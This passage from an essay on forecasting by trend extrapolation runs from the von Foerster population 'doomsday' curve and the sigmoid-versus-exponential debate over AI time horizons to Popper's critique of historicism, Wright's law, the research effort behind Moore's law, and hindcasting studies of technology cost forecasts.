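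In the 1970s the statistician Hirotugu Akaike gave a better reason to prefer simpler curves. A curve with more parameters can follow the noise in the old measurements more closely, so it may predict new ones worse. Under Akaike's criterion, an extra parameter is worth adding only if it raises the logarithm of the likelihood by more than 1, where the likelihood is the probability of the data under the fitted curve. For Moore's chips, the exponential does better on this criterion because the sigmoid's third parameter barely improves the fit.

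That is a real argument, but it applies only to new measurements from the same range as the old ones. For Moore, these would be measurements of other chips made between 1959 and 1965, a period in which the two curves hardly differ. The penalty protects a forecaster against mistaking noise for a pattern, but it doesn't show that the pattern will continue beyond the data.

### Infinity on 13 November 2026

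In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, published a hyperbola for the population of the world in the journal *Science*. They had collected 24 population estimates that ran from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. It missed the estimates by about 7% on average. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026, and the authors named this date "doomsday". The precision was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way.

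Because the exponent is so close to 1, this formula has the population doubling whenever the time left until doomsday halves. From 1960, the next doubling would take about 33 years. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that doublings would take five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also gives a reason for choosing a hyperbola. It notes that sigmoids fit fruit flies in milk bottles, where more flies mean harder competition for a fixed amount of food, so growth slows. But people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at feeding its members and keeping them alive. Its growth rate would then rise with its size, which gives a hyperbola. The forecast therefore had a mechanism and a good fit over almost two thousand years, which is more than most technology forecasts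 have.

For three decades it did well. The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to the predicted doomsday.

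Yet the pattern had broken long before. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then declined, whereas the formula required it to rise steadily from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.7% by 1990. Because growth in the 1960s was faster than the formula required, the real population got ahead of the forecast, and it took about twenty years of slowing growth to lose that lead. The forecast would therefore have looked successful throughout the 1980s to anyone who checked only the number of people, but someone who checked the growth rate or the number of children per woman could have seen much earlier that it would fail.

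Cohen explains the failure by saying that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is right about the formula but a little unfair to von Foerster and his coauthors, whose paper ends by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would bring the average family down to just above two children. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster and describes it as tongue-in-cheek, a demonstration that induction from past data fails for systems that regulate themselves. The forecast was also explicitly conditional: population would approach infinity *if* it went on growing as it had for two millennia, and the 24 estimates gave no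 evidence about whether it would.

A fit can easily look more secure than it is. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years from the evidence then available, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These narrowing margins measure how precisely one could estimate t₀, the predicted date, assuming that the hyperbola is the right curve. If it is the wrong curve, the error could be much larger than the margin.

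They also remarked that reaching doomsday meant extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation. That is about right in years, but under their formula the population doubles about five times between the time of Christ and 1958 and infinitely many times between 1958 and doomsday. How far a forecast goes beyond its data therefore depends on the scale, as does whether the line looks straight.

### From population to world output

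In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer found a similar pattern in a longer record. Over most of the past million years, population had grown faster the larger it was. His explanation resembles von Foerster's: more people produce more ideas, which everyone can then use. Kremer's model allowed population growth to slow once people became rich enough to prefer fewer children, so it did not predict an infinite population.

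In 2020, David Roodman published a hyperbolic model with random shocks, fitted to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything people produce) over about twelve thousand years. The model's median date for infinite output was 2047. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as natural resources, and noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than the model would predict.

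In 2000, Robin Hanson had described much the same history as a series of exponential modes, which he identified with hunting, farming and industry, each growing about a hundred times faster than the one before. Over a long enough period, a few exponentials in a row look like one hyperbola. But Roodman's curve implies that growth should already be accelerating towards a date that can be calculated, while Hanson's model implies that it should stay steady until a new mode begins, perhaps with a doubling time measured in days. The record contains only two or three such changes, so it gives very little idea of when the next would come. Historical estimates of output are too rough to decide between the models, and those for years before about 1800 are partly guesswork.

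### A ceiling for AI time horizons

The population forecast used a curve that was too steep. An AI forecast from February 2026 used one that was too shallow, and the outcome was known within weeks.

An AI system's time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system completes with 50% probability. In 2025, METR found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of the 15 systems that had set the record when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so on this curve, progress had been slowing for eight months when the paper appeared.

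METR had also tried a sigmoid and found an inflection point far in the future. Much of the difference between the dates given by the same formula comes from how each fit measured error. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizon itself.

Suppose a curve gives a horizon of three minutes for an early system whose actual horizon was three seconds, and two and a half hours for a recent system whose actual horizon was two hours. In minutes, the errors are about 3 and 30, so after squaring, the recent one counts about a hundred times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the errors are factors of 60 and 1.25, so after their logarithms are squared, the early one counts more than three hundred times as much. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few systems and can treat everything before 2023 as roughly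 zero, while a fit in logarithms has to follow the whole rise from GPT-2 onwards.

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. These figures must be in squared minutes, because in squared hours the exponential's typical error would be about 18 hours, longer than any horizon in the data. The typical errors are therefore about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential, so the sigmoid appears to fit much better. If we applied Akaike's criterion to these numbers, the sigmoid would lose 2 points for its extra parameter and gain about 38 for its better fit.

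But METR's curve was not meant to minimise errors in minutes, so this comparison puts it at a disadvantage. Another pair of figures in the paper shows how large such an effect can be. Ge and colleagues also built a model in which the horizon is the product of two components, the ability of the basic language model and the gain from training it to reason step by step. The model's error was 204 with sigmoids for both components and 2,875 with exponentials. The exponential version includes METR's curve as a limiting case, in which the gain from reasoning shrinks to nothing, so with parameters chosen to minimise error in minutes it could hardly have done worse than METR's 340. Ge and colleagues instead fitted it to the systems' success on individual tasks, so the table of errors compares fitting methods as much as curve shapes.

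The paper acknowledges most of this. It calls the comparison unfair because the methods minimise different quantities. It also notes that it tests every curve on the same data used to fit it, and that some of its models have more parameters than METR's. It calls continued exponential growth plausible and says it aims to show how fragile such forecasts are rather than to make a rigorous one.

I think there was good reason at the time to prefer the logarithmic scale, because the uncertainty in a time horizon grows with the horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate for GPT-2 was never uncertain by hours. Squared error in minutes makes sense if every measurement is equally uncertain in minutes, and these measurements are not.

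A sigmoid is also harder to justify on a logarithmic scale, because its percentage growth falls along its whole length and has halved by the inflection point. AI models' time horizons had, if anything, been growing faster since 2024 than before. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects the sigmoid because the data show no slowdown, and adds that when only the left side of the curve is available, small differences in the data "yield wildly different asymptotes".

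Progress can also be measured by the difficulty of the tasks AI systems can do, rather than by minutes or their logarithm. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and estimated how difficult each task was for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. If ability rose steadily, the time horizon would grow faster while systems crossed the 2-to-30-minute range. Growth can therefore be exponential in human working time and have some other shape in difficulty, and the data fit both descriptions equally well.

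### What happened to the plateau

A sigmoid levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. OpenAI released GPT-5 two months after the supposed inflection point of the curve that Ge and colleagues fitted, and METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. The curve therefore implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the ceiling. METR had added it to its list in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, with a horizon of about five hours, but it is not among the 15 systems in the fit. METR added Opus 4.6 later in February, and even the lower end of its wide confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Alexander gave the paper first place in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall of Fame".

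By November the gap was much larger. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that METR's new measurements give recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of about a working week, roughly ten times the ceiling, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The two-component model, which allowed growth to continue for longer, stayed close to METR's line until about July 2026 and then flattened. The new measurements don't show this flattening either. They do show uneven performance, with AI systems still weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked the systems to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

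METR's long-run exponential trend was also too low, though by far less than the sigmoid. Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but the horizon reached a working week, about twice that, before then. A line fitted only to the points since 2024 would have been steeper and more accurate. The data also leave open which period to fit, and a forecaster who chose the recent period would have needed a reason to think that the faster pace was more than noise.

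### What has to come from elsewhere

Forecasters can still use statistical comparison to reject curves that fit the existing data badly. METR found, for instance, that an exponential described the horizons of systems released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. Statistical comparison can also show that a curve is too complex for the data, as a curve with six parameters would be for 15 points. Once new data arrive, forecasters can use them to test predictions made beforehand. This is a far harder test than fitting old data, and the February sigmoid failed it.

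None of this locates a ceiling when the data are still far below it. The sigmoid's ceiling, K, has to come from knowledge of what is growing. Epidemiologists can forecast a plateau from the first weeks of an epidemic because they know how many people there are to infect. Ge and colleagues say something similar about their own model: whether AI progress levels off depends on whether there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and only knowledge of the field could answer that.

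Forecasters also need information from outside the data series, such as how people made the measurements, to estimate the size of the errors. They need outside evidence to judge whether the mechanism behind a curve still operates, too. For world population, birth records provided that evidence decades before the total departed from von Foerster's curve.

A forecaster who prefers the exponential must also justify that choice. An exponential looks modest because it has no ceiling to justify, but it assumes that any limits are too far away to matter before the date being forecast. In 1965 Moore could defend that assumption for ten years with facts about silicon, but a forecaster who has only the trend line has no defense for it.

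## Whether the causes behind a trend must stay the same

A trend can apparently outlast one of its causes, so it matters which conditions it depends on. Engineers had nearly run out of clever ways to pack components onto chips by 1975, yet chips kept improving for decades. Moore's 1965 defense of his exponential trend, by contrast, seems to require that the same causes continue.

### Laws and trends

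The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic warning against assuming that a trend must continue. *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) attacks the belief, which he called historicism, that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict the future, as Marxists claimed to do. Popper thought this belief confused laws with trends. A law holds for every case of some kind, at any time and place, whereas a trend happened in one place over one period.

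Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints Popper's example of a broken thread. To explain the break, we need a law, that threads of this structure break under any weight above one pound, and a fact about the case, that someone hung two pounds on this one. Popper called such facts initial conditions. If someone instead adds an ounce to such a thread every morning, it holds for sixteen days. Anyone who extends the trend will expect it to hold on the seventeenth day too, but it breaks because the weight has risen above one pound, even though the law hasn't changed.

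Popper accepted that trends exist and are useful to know about. He thought an explained trend lasts as long as certain conditions last, and that these conditions "may sometimes be trends" themselves. He thought it was a mistake to believe in what he called absolute trends, which continue whatever the conditions. For example, we should hardly expect the means of production to keep accumulating, as Marx thought they tend to, in a population that is shrinking fast.

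The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains why Popper rejected the historicists' comparison of historical prediction to astronomy, where eclipses are predicted unconditionally and far in advance. Astronomers base an eclipse forecast on laws of motion and the information that the conditions for applying them hold. They can rely on that information because the solar system's motions repeat and empty space isolates it from outside influences. Few other systems are this repetitive and isolated, and an industry certainly isn't, because it depends on wars, interest rates and the ideas of its engineers.

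Popper advised people to keep trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, adds that nobody can be sure of having thought of them all, and that a longer forecast gives conditions more time to change. Suppose a trend depends on five conditions, each with an independent 3% chance of failing in any year. All five have an 86% chance of lasting one year, but only a 22% chance of lasting ten. These figures hold only if nothing can replace a condition that fails, and in technology something often can.

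People still use Popper's distinction in arguments about AI. The essay *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* contrasts climate projections, which draw on physical laws, with forecasts of advanced AI, which draw on trends such as Moore's law. It was a reply to Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who thought the two differed only in degree. The essay overstates the contrast. Physicists can calculate how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet, but the temperature in 2100 also depends on future emissions, which physical laws don't determine. Climate scientists therefore make their projections explicitly conditional on emissions. Daniel suggested that AI forecasters could similarly state what computing power will cost if Moore's law continues. That is a legitimate forecast, but it assumes that the trend will continue,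 which is what the forecasters need to justify.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Another of Popper's arguments counts more directly against technology forecasts. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow, because "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. Popper later worked out a proof that the growth of knowledge cannot be predicted in this way, and credited the technique to the mathematician Alan Turing.

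Popper himself said that his argument only rules out predicting events to the extent that new knowledge affects them. An economist can still predict what will happen under stated conditions. Social scientists can therefore still predict a great deal, but technology forecasters can predict less, because new knowledge produces much of the outcome they are forecasting. In 1965, for example, nobody could have described the methods chipmakers would use in 1985.

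Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the middle step is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means things people will know and we don't, then of course we don't know them, but it doesn't follow that there will be any such things. To reach a conclusion about the real future, Popper has to add that knowledge has kept growing in unexpected ways and will continue to. This is very likely true, but the reason for believing it is a past trend. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends Popper against some critics but concludes that the argument rests on a weak form of historicism.

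A forecaster can also predict that people will discover how to do something without knowing how they will do it. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people foresaw television but had no idea how to make a television set. A trend forecast requires even less foresight, since it doesn't have to name any invention. The University of Turku's *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?* similarly objects that arguments against forecasting science assume the forecaster wants to predict particular discoveries.

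### Predictable totals

A life insurer can closely estimate how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Technological progress could be predictable in the same way, even if nobody knows which inventions will succeed. Suppose a hundred engineering teams each have an independent, even chance of finding an equally valuable improvement. The expected number of successes is 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so the total will be within 10% of the forecast about two times in three. With only four teams, the expected number is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, or half the forecast. The relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent contributions. If improvements multiply each other, as they do in chips, the same reasoning applies to their logarithms.

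The averaging stops working if the contributions share a cause. If one government pays all hundred teams, having that many teams gives no protection against the government canceling the program. Averaging also helps little if one invention matters more than all the others combined, because the total is then about as hard to predict as that invention.

There is some evidence that progress depends less on particular people than it seems to. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person made independently at about the same time, such as calculus, which both Newton and Leibniz developed. If one inventor had died young, another would probably have produced the same result. But the list leaves out everything that only one person invented and everything that nobody did. It is also weak evidence about speed, since an invention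 can be inevitable once its preconditions exist and still arrive twenty years later than a trend line requires.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) examine the costs of 53 technologies. They grant that every technology "has its own story", but they hold that long-run trends tend to be consistent enough to forecast without knowing those stories. Their examples also show that technologies do not always get cheaper. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,300 between 1956 and 2013, while coal had no long-run price trend and nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive.

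Popper remarked that watching one caterpillar, however carefully, will not help anyone predict that it will turn into a butterfly. That is true of the first caterpillar, but someone who has watched fifty is much better placed to predict what the next one will do. Forecasters can learn from comparing technologies in a similar way. The comparison can't establish whether the next technology is like the others, but knowing what makes a growth rate steady helps a forecaster judge that.

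### Learning from production

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of building an airplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. According to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Wright's explanation was that workers gained experience with the process and the materials, and had better tools. People have since found the same pattern, now called Wright's law, in many other products. It has the form

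C = C₀ × P^(−w)

where P is cumulative production (the number of units ever made), C₀ is the cost of the first unit and C the cost of the latest. Doubling P multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If that factor is 0.8, a typical value, the two-hundredth airplane costs 80% as much as the hundredth. The learning rate is then 20%, and w is about 0.32.

The formula doesn't mention time. Suppose, however, that cumulative production grows by the same fraction g every year, so that after t years P = P₀(1 + g)^t. Substituting this into Wright's law gives

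C = C₀P₀^(−w) × (1 + g)^(−wt)

The first part is constant, and the second shrinks by the same factor every year. So when production grows exponentially, cost falls exponentially. With a learning rate of 20%, the cost falls as follows.

| Yearly growth of cumulative production | Time to double | Yearly fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6 years | 8.1% |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 3.0% |
| 2% | 35 years | 0.6% |

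If yearly output has grown by 30% a year for a long time, cumulative production grows by 30% a year too. But if yearly output stays constant, each year adds a smaller percentage to the total. With constant output from the start, the eleventh year adds 10% and the fifty-first adds 2%. Costs still fall, but more slowly each year.

Under Wright's law, a trend can slow down while its cause works as before. A forecaster who has seen costs fall by 8% a year will expect them to fall by 57% over the next decade. If growth in cumulative production drops to 10% a year at the start of that decade, costs will fall by only 26%, even though workers still learn as much from each doubling. The example also illustrates Popper's remark that the conditions behind a trend may themselves be trends.

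The usual data make it hard to tell whether production is responsible for falling costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) studied 51 products and technologies and found that cumulative production mostly grew along a fairly smooth exponential, in which case Wright's law and a plain exponential in time make nearly the same predictions. Separating the effect of production from the passage of time requires periods when production speeds up and slows down, so the smoothest trends, which look the most trustworthy, are the least useful for identifying causes.

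Falling costs may also cause production to grow, because people buy more when prices fall. The Second World War offers a partial test, since military orders rose because of the war rather than because weapons had become cheaper. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reports that growing experience and a separate time trend contributed about equally to the fall in the cost of military products. If this holds more widely, doubling the growth of production would make costs fall faster, but less than twice as fast.

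Lafond and colleagues consider a simple time trend just as good as a production-based model, and more convenient, for a forecast that assumes business as usual. But when something is about to change production, such as a subsidy for solar panels or a nearly full market, a forecaster has to know how much of the past decline in costs came from production, which the time trend can't show.

### Invention as search

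Wright's law describes how costs fall but doesn't explain why they should fall as a power of cumulative production. In 1986 John Muth proposed that inventing is like making random draws. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a simple version of this idea and then extends it.

In a simple model, an engineer tries designs at random. Each design's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the engineer keeps a new design only if it is cheaper than the current one. On average, one try in ten improves on a cost of 0.1, and one in twenty improves on a cost of 0.05. Each improvement halves the cost on average but makes the next one harder to find. After t tries the expected cost is 1/(1 + t), which soon approximates a power law with exponent 1.

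Real costs fall more slowly than that. McNerney and colleagues explain the difference by the way parts of a design depend on one another. In their model, changing one component also changes the costs of some others, and engineers accept the change only if the group's total cost falls. Halving the cost of a single independent component halves the chance that a random try will improve on it. In a group of three, all three new costs have to be low together, so halving the group's cost divides the chance by eight.

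If every component belongs to groups of size d, the exponent in the simplest case is 1/d. For d = 3, costs fall by about 20% for each doubling of the number of tries, which is close to the typical learning rate. The number of components in the whole technology doesn't affect the long-run rate, but how evenly they are connected affects how steady progress is. If many components are about equally hard to improve, their separate successes average out and costs fall steadily. If one component is much harder to improve than the rest, it comes to dominate the total cost, which then stays flat for long periods and drops suddenly whenever someone finds a better version of that component.

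In this model, the pool of possible designs stays the same, but no particular invention has to recur, and nobody could predict the next one. The model also assumes the designs have no lower limit on cost, so there is always a better one to find. If raw materials alone cost 0.05, the curve will flatten there, and this will be hard to predict from earlier progress.

Search also makes a steady exponential harder to explain. With a constant number of tries per year, progress slows, so the number of tries has to grow exponentially for costs to keep falling by the same percentage every year. McNerney and colleagues recover Wright's law by treating each unit produced as one try, so growing production supplies the additional tries. Where production doesn't supply them, someone has to pay for more research.

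### The research effort behind Moore's law

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research effort in the semiconductor industry in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided semiconductor firms' total research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers to get the number of researchers the money could have paid for. That number grew by a factor of about 18 between the early 1970s and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Each researcher therefore contributed about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

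The figure is approximate because firms also spend research money on goals other than density, such as lower power use. But that spending can't easily explain such a large decline, and the same paper found that research on crop yields and medicine also became less productive.

An eighteenfold increase in researchers over some 21 doublings means each doubling required about 14% more researchers than the one before. If the industry had stopped adding researchers in 2014 and the research needed had kept rising at this rate, each doubling would have taken about 14% longer than the last. After about fifteen years, a doubling would have taken nearly four years instead of two, even with no change in silicon or in the ability of engineers.

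The line on Moore's graph stayed straight because two opposing trends happened to roughly balance. Ideas became harder to find, but firms paid more people to look for them. A forecaster who sees only the line might think that nothing important has changed.

### Forecasts that people work to fulfil

Spending may have risen by just enough because companies expected the trend to continue. A new generation of chips requires lithography machines, chemicals, masks and design software, which mostly come from different companies. A supplier has nobody to sell to if it is ready two years early, and loses its customers if it is two years late. If everyone expects the next generation in a given year, each company has good reason to be ready by then, and the expectation comes true.

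From the early 1990s the American chip industry published these expectations in a roadmap, which became international at the end of the decade. It listed the line widths and other targets for each future generation, and the problems that nobody had yet solved. Researchers could see from it where the trend was about to fail and work on those problems first. The solutions could be quite new, as long as they were ready on schedule.

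Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts the "Oedipus effect". In an interview quoted in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, he recalled that the Marxist argument that swayed him as a young communist combined a prophecy with the command to "help to bring about the inevitable". Chipmakers needed no such command because meeting the forecast was profitable.

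Coordination can make a rate steadier, but it doesn't explain why the rate is what it is. A schedule of one generation every three years was also self-fulfilling until chipmakers moved to one every two years. An industry also can't meet a target that is physically impossible or that costs more than customers will pay. The last edition of the international roadmap came out in 2016. By then, few companies could still afford to build factories for chips with the smallest features. With fewer companies involved, the trend depends more on each one's decisions, and their differences average out less, which makes the total less predictable.

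### Technologies that replace each other

Sometimes a trend continues because a new technology takes over as the old one reaches its limits. Computers went from mechanical relays to vacuum tubes, then to separate transistors, and then to integrated circuits, while the cost of a calculation kept falling. Progress within each technology may have followed a sigmoid, with progress across the whole series looking more like an exponential.

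Ge and colleagues, whose sigmoid for AI time horizons failed within weeks, also proved a theorem about this situation. They consider k technologies whose effects multiply. Each follows a sigmoid with a ceiling of 1, and the inflection points come at equal intervals α, with α at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here x is time. The theorem gives upper and lower bounds for f in three periods.

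- **Before x = 0:** f grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(kx).
- **Between 0 and kα:** f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), so it keeps growing, but at a falling rate.
- **After kα:** f stays between 1/4 and 1.

Well before its inflection point, a sigmoid is almost the exponential e^(x − iα), so it adds 1 to the growth rate of the product. It adds nothing well after that point, when it is almost constant. The growth rate of the product is therefore about equal to the number of technologies that are still growing. With four technologies, it starts at 4 and falls to 3, 2, 1 and 0 as they level off one after another.

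A fixed set of technologies doesn't produce steady growth, even if their inflection points are evenly spaced. Ge and colleagues write that progress continues exponentially until the last inflection point, but that the base of the exponential shrinks along the way, so growth slows throughout the middle period. The rate stays at 4 only if a new technology starts growing each time an old one stops.

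Suppose a new technology arrives every five years, has no effect before it arrives, and eventually multiplies performance by ten. Performance then grows by an average of 58% a year and doubles about every 18 months. If the technologies start arriving every ten years instead, growth falls to 26% a year. A forecast based on past growth would hold even if each technology were a complete surprise, as long as the size of their effects and the time between them stayed about the same on average.

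If new technologies stop appearing, the trend can continue for some time because the latest one is still growing. Someone who watches only total performance won't notice the problem until that technology levels off, perhaps years after its successor should have appeared.

Ge and colleagues fitted a two-component model to AI, in which the basic language model passed its inflection point in November 2024 and the gain from reasoning reached its inflection point in June 2026. They interpret METR's exponential as an implicit prediction that new breakthroughs will keep arriving. They find this reasonable because breakthroughs have been common over the past decade, but more are not guaranteed. Time horizons have grown since June 2026, which could mean that another advance took over or that the fitted ceilings were too low. Data on the horizons alone isn't enough to tell which.

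This kind of succession also looks more reliable in hindsight than it is. People draw the long graph of computing costs because each technology on it had a successor. Technologies that leveled off without a successor don't become part of a longer graph like this. The cruising speed of passenger aircraft, for example, has hardly risen since the 1960s. A forecaster would have to count technologies like these too to estimate how often successors arrive in time.

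### What would have to stay the same

These explanations need different things to stay constant, and each suggests something to monitor apart from the trend itself.

| What keeps the rate steady | What has to continue | What can change | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from production | The learning rate and the growth of production | Which improvements workers find | Sales growth and how much of the market is left |
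| Search for better designs | A supply of better designs and growing effort | Which designs succeed | Research spending and the effort each improvement takes |
| A shared roadmap | Firms' willingness and ability to meet the schedule | The methods they use | Delays, factory costs and firms dropping out |
| Successive technologies | The frequency and size of new advances | Every individual technology | How near the current one is to its limit and whether a successor already works |

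When a trend comes from learning or search, the same process must keep producing improvements, and production or research must also keep growing for the rate to stay steady. When a trend comes from a roadmap or a series of successive methods, its causes can change. Every method in use at the start may be gone by the end, provided that replacements keep arriving at a similar pace. Popper was therefore right that a trend depends on conditions, but the conditions that sustain it need not be the ones that started it.

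Forecasters still have to extrapolate. Forecasting costs with Wright's law requires a forecast of production, and when Lafond and colleagues tested the law on past data, they assumed that future production was known. A real forecaster has to extend the trend in production or research budgets, or the record of past breakthroughs. These are the kind of local facts that Norton thinks an induction needs, and they require their own evidence, but some are easier to check. A forecaster can count the households that don't yet own a product, or ask whether an industry could afford another eighteenfold increase in researchers.

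Such checks can show that a trend is getting harder to maintain, but not when it will end. At the average rate that Bloom and his coauthors found, the research effort behind Moore's law had already more than tripled by 1990, yet the doublings continued for more than twenty years after that.

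## How well extrapolation has predicted past technologies

Even without knowing when a trend will end, forecasters can measure how large their errors have usually been. The standard method is hindcasting, in which a researcher picks a past year, applies a fixed forecasting method to data up to that year, and compares the forecast with what happened. Repeating this for every possible year and many technologies yields thousands of errors without decades of waiting. Hindcasting is a harder test than checking how well a curve fits, because the curve is fitted without the data it has to predict. It is still easier than real forecasting, since the researcher may have chosen the method, and often the technologies, after seeing how things turned out.

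### Six laws and 62 technologies

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared how well six proposed laws forecast the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources and computer hardware. They used 10 to 39 years of annual cost and production data for each technology. For each technology and year, they fitted every law to the earlier data and forecast all the later costs.

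| Law | What the cost depends on | How it did |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative production up to the previous year | About as well as Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind, slightly worse at long horizons |
| Goddard | This year's production | Worse at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and yearly production | Worse at long horizons |
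| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Fitted the past well, predicted badly |

Nordhaus's law forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. They blamed overfitting to the noise in old data.

The other five laws produced 37,745 errors. The paper's summary puts the typical growth of error at 2.5% a year, but this figure refers to the square root of the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost. In terms of cost, a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.1 after one year, 1.5 after ten and nearly 3 after twenty. For comparison, if a cost falls by 7% a year, someone who assumes it will stay the same is off by a factor of 2 after ten years and 4 after twenty. Trend lines were therefore useful, but twenty-year forecasts were still rough.

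Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. How erratic a technology has been is therefore a better guide to the likely error than which of the better laws a forecaster chooses. The test also gave Wright's law the true production figures for later years, which a real forecaster would not have.

### A random walk with a steady drift

Nagy and colleagues drew a straight line through the logarithms of past costs and extended it, which treats any year above or below the line as a temporary deviation. Solar electricity costs had recently risen above the line, so their solar forecast began with a sharp drop back to the line in the first year.

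Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost instead. In their model, the logarithm of the cost follows a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change), and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. Shocks do not fade, so if a shortage pushes a price up by 20% this year, the forecast for every later year also goes up by 20%. Farmer and Lafond found that this model gave more accurate forecasts on average than the straight line, especially at short horizons.

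The forecast for T years ahead is the latest value of y plus T times the average annual change in y over the past m years. Here T is the forecast horizon, not a doubling time. The method assumes that the drift and the typical size of the shocks stay constant. It also assumes that every technology follows the same kind of process, with its own drift and K.

The error has two sources. Over T years, T new shocks accumulate, each with variance K², which gives a total variance of TK². The forecaster also doesn't know the true drift and has only an average of m noisy changes, which has variance K²/m. That mistake enters the forecast again every year, so after T years it is T times as large and its variance is T² times as large. Adding the two gives

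expected squared error = K² × (T + T²/m)

The term T comes from noise, and T²/m comes from not knowing the true rate. The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. With six years of costs (m = 5 yearly changes), a twenty-year forecast gives 20 + 80, so uncertainty about the rate accounts for four fifths of the expected squared error. More data would shrink only the 80. Short series need a further correction because the forecaster also has to estimate K. With m = 5, this correction doubles the expected squared error relative to the estimated K².

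Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies by making 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead. They used only six years of data for each forecast so that they could make as many as possible. The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size.

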